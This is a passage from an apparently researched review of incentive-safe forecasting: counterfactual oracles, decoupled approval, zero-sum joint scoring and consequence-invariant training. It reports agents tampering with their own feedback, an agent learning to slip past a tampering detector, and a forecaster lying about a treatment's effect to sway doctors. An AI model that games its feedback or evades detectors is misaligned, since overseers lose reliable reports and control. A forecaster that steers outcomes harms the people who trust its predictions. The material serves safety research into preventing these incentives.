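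A second oracle can undo the design. Suppose developers respond to an erasure by asking another oracle the same question and publishing its answer of 0.36. The success rate is then 50.4%, and the first oracle learns to forecast 0.504. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking again after an erasure, but the same problem could arise if two organizations each ran an oracle without coordinating their erasures. When one forecast is hidden, the other is usually public, so each oracle learns the success rate that the other's forecast produces. In the fundraising example, both forecasts end up at 0.6, as they would under repeated retraining. In the bank example, both could settle on a 90% chance of a run. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* concludes that counterfactual oracles are safer only to the degree that they make a model blind to its consequences, which depends partly on how several oracles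 interact.

The most serious objection is still that the forecasts can be badly wrong once people read them. One reply in the discussion is that an oracle that doesn't search for self-fulfilling prophecies will, with luck, cause only small ones by accident. This is plausible when forecasts have little influence, but then there was little incentive to steer outcomes anyway. When their influence is strong, developers need some other way to learn how people respond before they can correct the published forecast.

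### Decoupled approval

Decoupled approval lets a model learn while its outputs affect the world, but never rewards an output for its own effects. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, designed it for reinforcement learning agents that can tamper with their own feedback. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, a, and a supervisor judges the other, k. The update is a policy gradient on the judged action alone:

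θ ← θ + α d ∇ log π(k; θ),

where α is the step size and d is the approval that the agent observes for k.

Suppose the agent can press a button that adds an amount c to every approval score. In ordinary training, pressing the button raises the score for that action, so the agent learns to press it. Under decoupled approval, the supervisor judges an action k that is sampled independently of the action a the agent takes, and the extra c is added to the score for k. Because a and k are independent, the average contribution of c to the update is E[c] · E[∇ log π(k; θ)]. The second factor is always zero because the action probabilities sum to one, so pressing the button doesn't change the expected update.

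The same idea works for forecasts if the forecaster samples two reports, publishes one and scores the other on the outcome. If the reports have mean m, the expected update in the fundraising example is 2(f(m) − m), which is just the accuracy term, and the forecast settles at 0.6. Publishing a higher forecast still attracts donations, but the credit goes to an unrelated report. Context swapping relies on a similar separation, since it passes the benefit of an action to another learner.

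Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. Small apples are worth 1 point, and a large one behind a locked door is worth 10. The simulation stores each agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push, carry or throw. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

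| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

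The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is roughly the rate of accidental tampering. Decoupling brought the policy gradient agent down to that rate, but most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from approval itself. The approval agents consider only the current step, so they don't go looking for blocks to move, but they do move blocks they come across. Each result averages only two training runs, but tampering rates in the approval experiments varied by less than three points between runs.

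When the researchers tried the detector on an agent that had not trained against it, it caught every episode of tampering. An agent that trained against the detector learned to shift the blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. A penalty for influence works only if developers can detect the influence, which decoupling doesn't require.

This design requires the supervisor to judge actions that are never taken, which means imagining their results. In the experiments, the supervisor was a neural network trained on the true rewards, so it was close to ideal. The agents also needed about 100 million steps, far more than a person could judge. A forecaster doesn't need such a supervisor, because a scoring rule can grade an unpublished forecast as easily as a published one.

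The guarantee assumes that tampering changes the scores of all judged actions equally, which Uesato and colleagues call too strong an assumption for many real settings. The assumption fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise their own scores more than those of other actions. Forecasts can do this. In the bank example, publishing 0.9 makes a run likely, so an unpublished report of 0.9 then scores better than one of 0.1. Decoupling removes the reward for causing the run, but once most reports are near 0.9, the resulting runs keep them there. Uesato and colleagues suggest that their guarantee may still hold with high probability if the agent rarely chooses such actions, but that would not help a forecaster that already makes the harmful forecast routinely.

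### Competition under a zero-sum score

Forecasters can also say what would happen under each possible response and let people choose. Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. No single forecast is accurate, because a forecast of 90% triggers the care and a forecast of 20% prevents it. The forecast with the lowest expected loss is exactly 70%, so these patients don't get the extra care and 90% of them die.

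Two conditional forecasts, a 90% risk without the care and a 20% risk with it, would tell doctors what they need to know. But under squared error, an accurate forecast has an expected loss of 0.09 if the doctors withhold the care and 0.16 if they provide it, so a lone forecaster does better by falsely claiming that the care raises the risk to 95%. The doctors then withhold the care, and nobody tests the claim. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that for a single forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can rule out such lies if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best.

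Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and subtract the others' average score from each one's own:

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ) − average of s(pⱼ) over the other forecasters,

where s is an ordinary strictly proper score for the action taken. The scores always add up to zero. If every forecaster is honest, each expects a score of zero whichever action the doctors choose, so none gains by influencing the choice.

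The decision-maker also needs a suitable way to combine conflicting reports. In the main theorem, the decision-maker considers only the most favorable report about each action and takes the action that looks best. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the truly best action and all forecasts for that action are accurate.

The proof starts from the fact that every forecaster expects a score of zero in equilibrium, so a lie can't persist if another forecaster could score above zero by contradicting it. Suppose both forecasters say that extra care leads to a 95% risk. If one switches to the honest 20%, the doctors provide the care. The liar's expected loss is then higher by (0.95 − 0.2)² = 0.5625, and the honest forecaster gains that amount. If a lie instead makes a bad action look better than it is, another forecaster can report honestly about that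 action without changing the doctors' choice, and also gains.

The theorem assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities and that each one's report is the best response to the others'. Forecasters also have no strict incentive to be accurate about actions that nobody takes. Decision-makers can strengthen that incentive by choosing at random among several acceptable actions, without having to risk a terrible one.

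A zero-sum score helps even without conditional forecasts. When all the forecasters share one outcome, they benefit equally if it becomes more predictable, and subtracting the others' average score cancels that benefit. GRPO does the same for a group of G reports on one outcome, because subtracting the average of the other G − 1 rewards gives G/(G − 1) times the usual GRPO advantage. A single public forecast can still settle on a harmful fixed point, whereas conditional forecasts let people see the alternatives.

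Hudson tested the zero-sum score in the toy environment described earlier, in which a network learned to steer a simulated decision-maker among eight actions. In one version, the network competed against a frozen copy of itself. In the other, it used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, to produce two slightly different predictions. Both versions kept improving in accuracy across all eight actions, and the decision-maker's results kept improving after the point where they leveled off for the network without competition.

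A second experiment started with networks that had already learned to steer. Competition against an exact copy reduced the steering about as fast as blocking the gradient through the decision. This is expected because the gradient through the decision is multiplied by the difference between the two scores, which is zero when the predictions are identical. The dropout version reduced steering faster and further. Hudson suggests this is because, when the predictions differ slightly, the more accurate one is rewarded for getting its action chosen.

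The simulated decision-maker gave every action some chance of selection, so even a bad forecast about a rarely chosen action was sometimes tested. In a hospital that always takes the best-looking action, two copies of one model could both wrongly predict that extra care is harmful, and the hospital would never provide the care that would expose the error. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the forecasters' predictions are based on the truth. Hudson replies that differences in information matter less when the forecasters are parts of the same model, and that the dropout networks disagreed without becoming dishonest. This reply addresses disagreement better than shared mistakes.

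The list of actions also has to be detailed, because a forecaster that compares only restaurants can still influence what a diner orders. A detailed list can be very long, but Hudson shows that repeatedly splitting it in half and comparing the halves finds the best of a thousand actions in about ten comparisons.

Hudson also proved that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can provide this incentive for honesty. Developers therefore shouldn't expect this incentive to arise unless they build it in.

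### Consequence-invariant training

Bengio and colleagues start from a rule that no part of the training procedure, including the objective, the update rule and the choice of checkpoints, may reward, penalize or rank a predictor because of what its published answers cause. The rule covers predicted and desired consequences as well as observed ones, so developers can't get around it by simulating the consequences. A policy gradient on individually published forecasts would break the rule, as would keeping the checkpoint with the lowest loss in live use.

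The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences. During training, it has to answer questions about what would happen if someone published a given forecast. Bengio and colleagues treat publication as an intervention, written do(·), which sets the forecast from outside. Setting the forecast to 0.8 can change the campaign's future but gives no evidence about its past, whereas a forecaster's choice to announce 0.8 would be evidence that the campaign was already strong. In the fundraising example, a good predictor would give a 68% chance of success if the published forecast were set to 0.8, and 60% if it were set to 0.6.

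The separate program around the predictor then decides what to publish. It looks for a forecast q that satisfies

q = Q(success | do(published forecast = q)),

where Q is the predictor's answer. This is the condition for a fixed point, and here it gives 0.6. If there are several fixed points, the program can prefer the one with the lowest predicted chance of harm, which is 0.1 in the bank example. If there is no fixed point, it can publish the forecast that comes closest to satisfying the condition.

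The program can also publish nothing. It compares the predicted log-odds of a specified harm, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), with and without publication. For example, if a bank run has a 10% chance without a forecast and a 90% chance after a published forecast of 90%, publication raises the log-odds by about 4.4. The program withholds any answer that would raise the log-odds by at least a set amount. The system as a whole therefore does select outputs based on their consequences, but the criteria are in code that people can read. People must still define the harm, and the safeguard is only as reliable as the predictor's estimates of that harm's probability.

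### What the formal condition rules out

Bengio and colleagues also want a mathematical definition of indifference to outcomes. They consider ways of reshuffling possible futures that leave the past unchanged and give every event the same prior probability as before. Swapping heads and tails for a fair coin that someone will toss tomorrow is a simple example. A predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same under every such reshuffling:

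Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx),

where σ is the reshuffling, x is the information in the question and y is the event. A training objective is invariant if it gives a predictor and its reshuffled version the same loss, and a training process is invariant if it treats their updates alike. Bengio and colleagues require this of training but not of every predictor along the way, since a half-trained network will make lopsided errors.

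The ideal Bayesian forecaster meets the condition because its answers depend only on the prior and past data, and the reshuffling changes neither. An objective that rewards particular outcomes does not meet it. Suppose an objective gives one of two equally accurate predictors a lower loss only because that predictor makes heads more likely than tails. Swapping heads and tails would then give the other predictor the lower loss, but an invariant objective gives each predictor the same loss before and after the swap.

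The random-walk example from the previous section, in which a series of accurate forecasts steers a quantity z to 20, shows what this achieves. Swapping up and down is an allowed reshuffling here. Let b(z) be the forecast chance of moving up minus one half. Invariance then requires

b(−z) = −b(z),

so b(0) must be zero. Steering to 20 from every starting point would require an upward push at zero, which this rules out.

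This protection is only partial. A predictor can still steer the quantity toward zero, and it can pull toward 20 if it has a matching pull toward −20. It could push positive values toward 20 and negative values toward −20, with chance determining whether the quantity first becomes positive or negative. Bengio and colleagues get a stronger result by placing the quantity on a ring and adding a random offset to its position after deployment. All positions are then equivalent, so an invariant predictor can't steer toward any particular one.

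The condition depends on symmetries, and many real questions have few. In the fundraising example, swapping success with failure and p with 1 − p turns f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p into a different response, 0.24 + 0.4p, so the swap isn't allowed and places no limit on a preference for success. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on how many symmetries there are and on whether the predictor's questions can express the reshuffled events, but they leave that analysis to later work. The random-walk result also assumes a prior that treats all published forecasts as equally likely.

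An objective can be perfectly symmetric and still create the incentive that this reference is mainly about. The same swap leaves the earlier map f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p unchanged, and the map's performative risk is equal at p and 1 − p. An objective that minimizes this risk therefore treats success and failure alike, but it still rewards moving from the accurate forecast of 0.5 to 0 or 1. The informal ban clearly forbids this objective, even though it passes the symmetry check.

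### What remains open

Bengio and colleagues say that the formal condition is hard to test or certify from a predictor's behavior, but they expect that developers could build an objective that satisfies it by definition. They may eventually want a weaker condition. They argue that an objective which rewards a predictor for bringing about preferred outcomes breaks the formal condition, but they do not argue the converse, and they call for more work on how the condition relates to the informal ban.

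The ban applies to each training run separately, so a sequence of runs can obey it and still amount to a slow form of repeated retraining. Bengio and colleagues allow a later run to use a larger dataset that includes outcomes observed after earlier predictions were published. Suppose the first run trains on campaigns without a forecast and produces a forecast of 0.36, and 50.4% of the next campaigns succeed once it is published. If the second run pools these two groups, equal in size, without accounting for which forecasts donors saw, its forecast is 0.432. With another group of the same size added, the third run's forecast is 0.466, and later forecasts keep rising slowly toward 0.6.

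Retraining on outcomes that earlier forecasts may have affected doesn't bring back a reward for steering, because each run treats those outcomes as fixed evidence, but it does make the result depend on the starting point again. If early forecasts contribute to bank runs, later predictors may learn that such banks usually fail. Recording each published forecast as an intervention would help, since a predictor could then learn how forecasts affect banks, and the publishing program could choose the safer fixed point. The paper also bars developers from letting deployment results influence which future predictors they select. In practice, they would have to use those results as data but ignore them when deciding which training methods to keep.

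The design is also demanding to implement. The predictor needs a dataset that separates verified facts from claims that somebody made. Bengio and colleagues specify what converting data into this form must achieve, but they don't provide a finished method. They also don't start from a pretrained language model, whereas most developers now build forecasters from one. The paper reports no experiments, so it is unclear how accurate such a predictor would be.

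Most outside criticism concerns an earlier version of the plan, which Bengio calls Scientist AI. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a predictor without goals could still give dangerous advice. If asked how to cure cancer, it might describe steps that include building an AI agent to do the job. The 2026 paper proposes withholding answers that the predictor predicts would cause a specified harm. This works only if the harm has been specified and the predictor correctly predicts that the answer would cause it.

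The essay's other main objection is that a system can't learn what causes what without acting, so a purely passive predictor will fall behind systems that run experiments. Bengio and colleagues reply to a similar concern by separating the predictor from whoever acts. People or auditable programs can run experiments and search for information, and the predictor can learn from the results, as long as training never rewards it for the effects of its own outputs. They concede that their safety argument would not cover training the predictor itself through interaction and feedback.

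Forecasting is a good test of this reply because the predictor has to learn how people respond to its forecasts. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio about the plan, compares the predictor to a weather model that doesn't care what the weather is, but a weather model doesn't affect the weather. Old records often can't show how people respond (see the section on performative gradients), so someone has to publish varied forecasts and observe the results. A program could choose those forecasts at random. This would teach the predictor about its influence without rewarding it for using that influence, but it would also mislead some readers.
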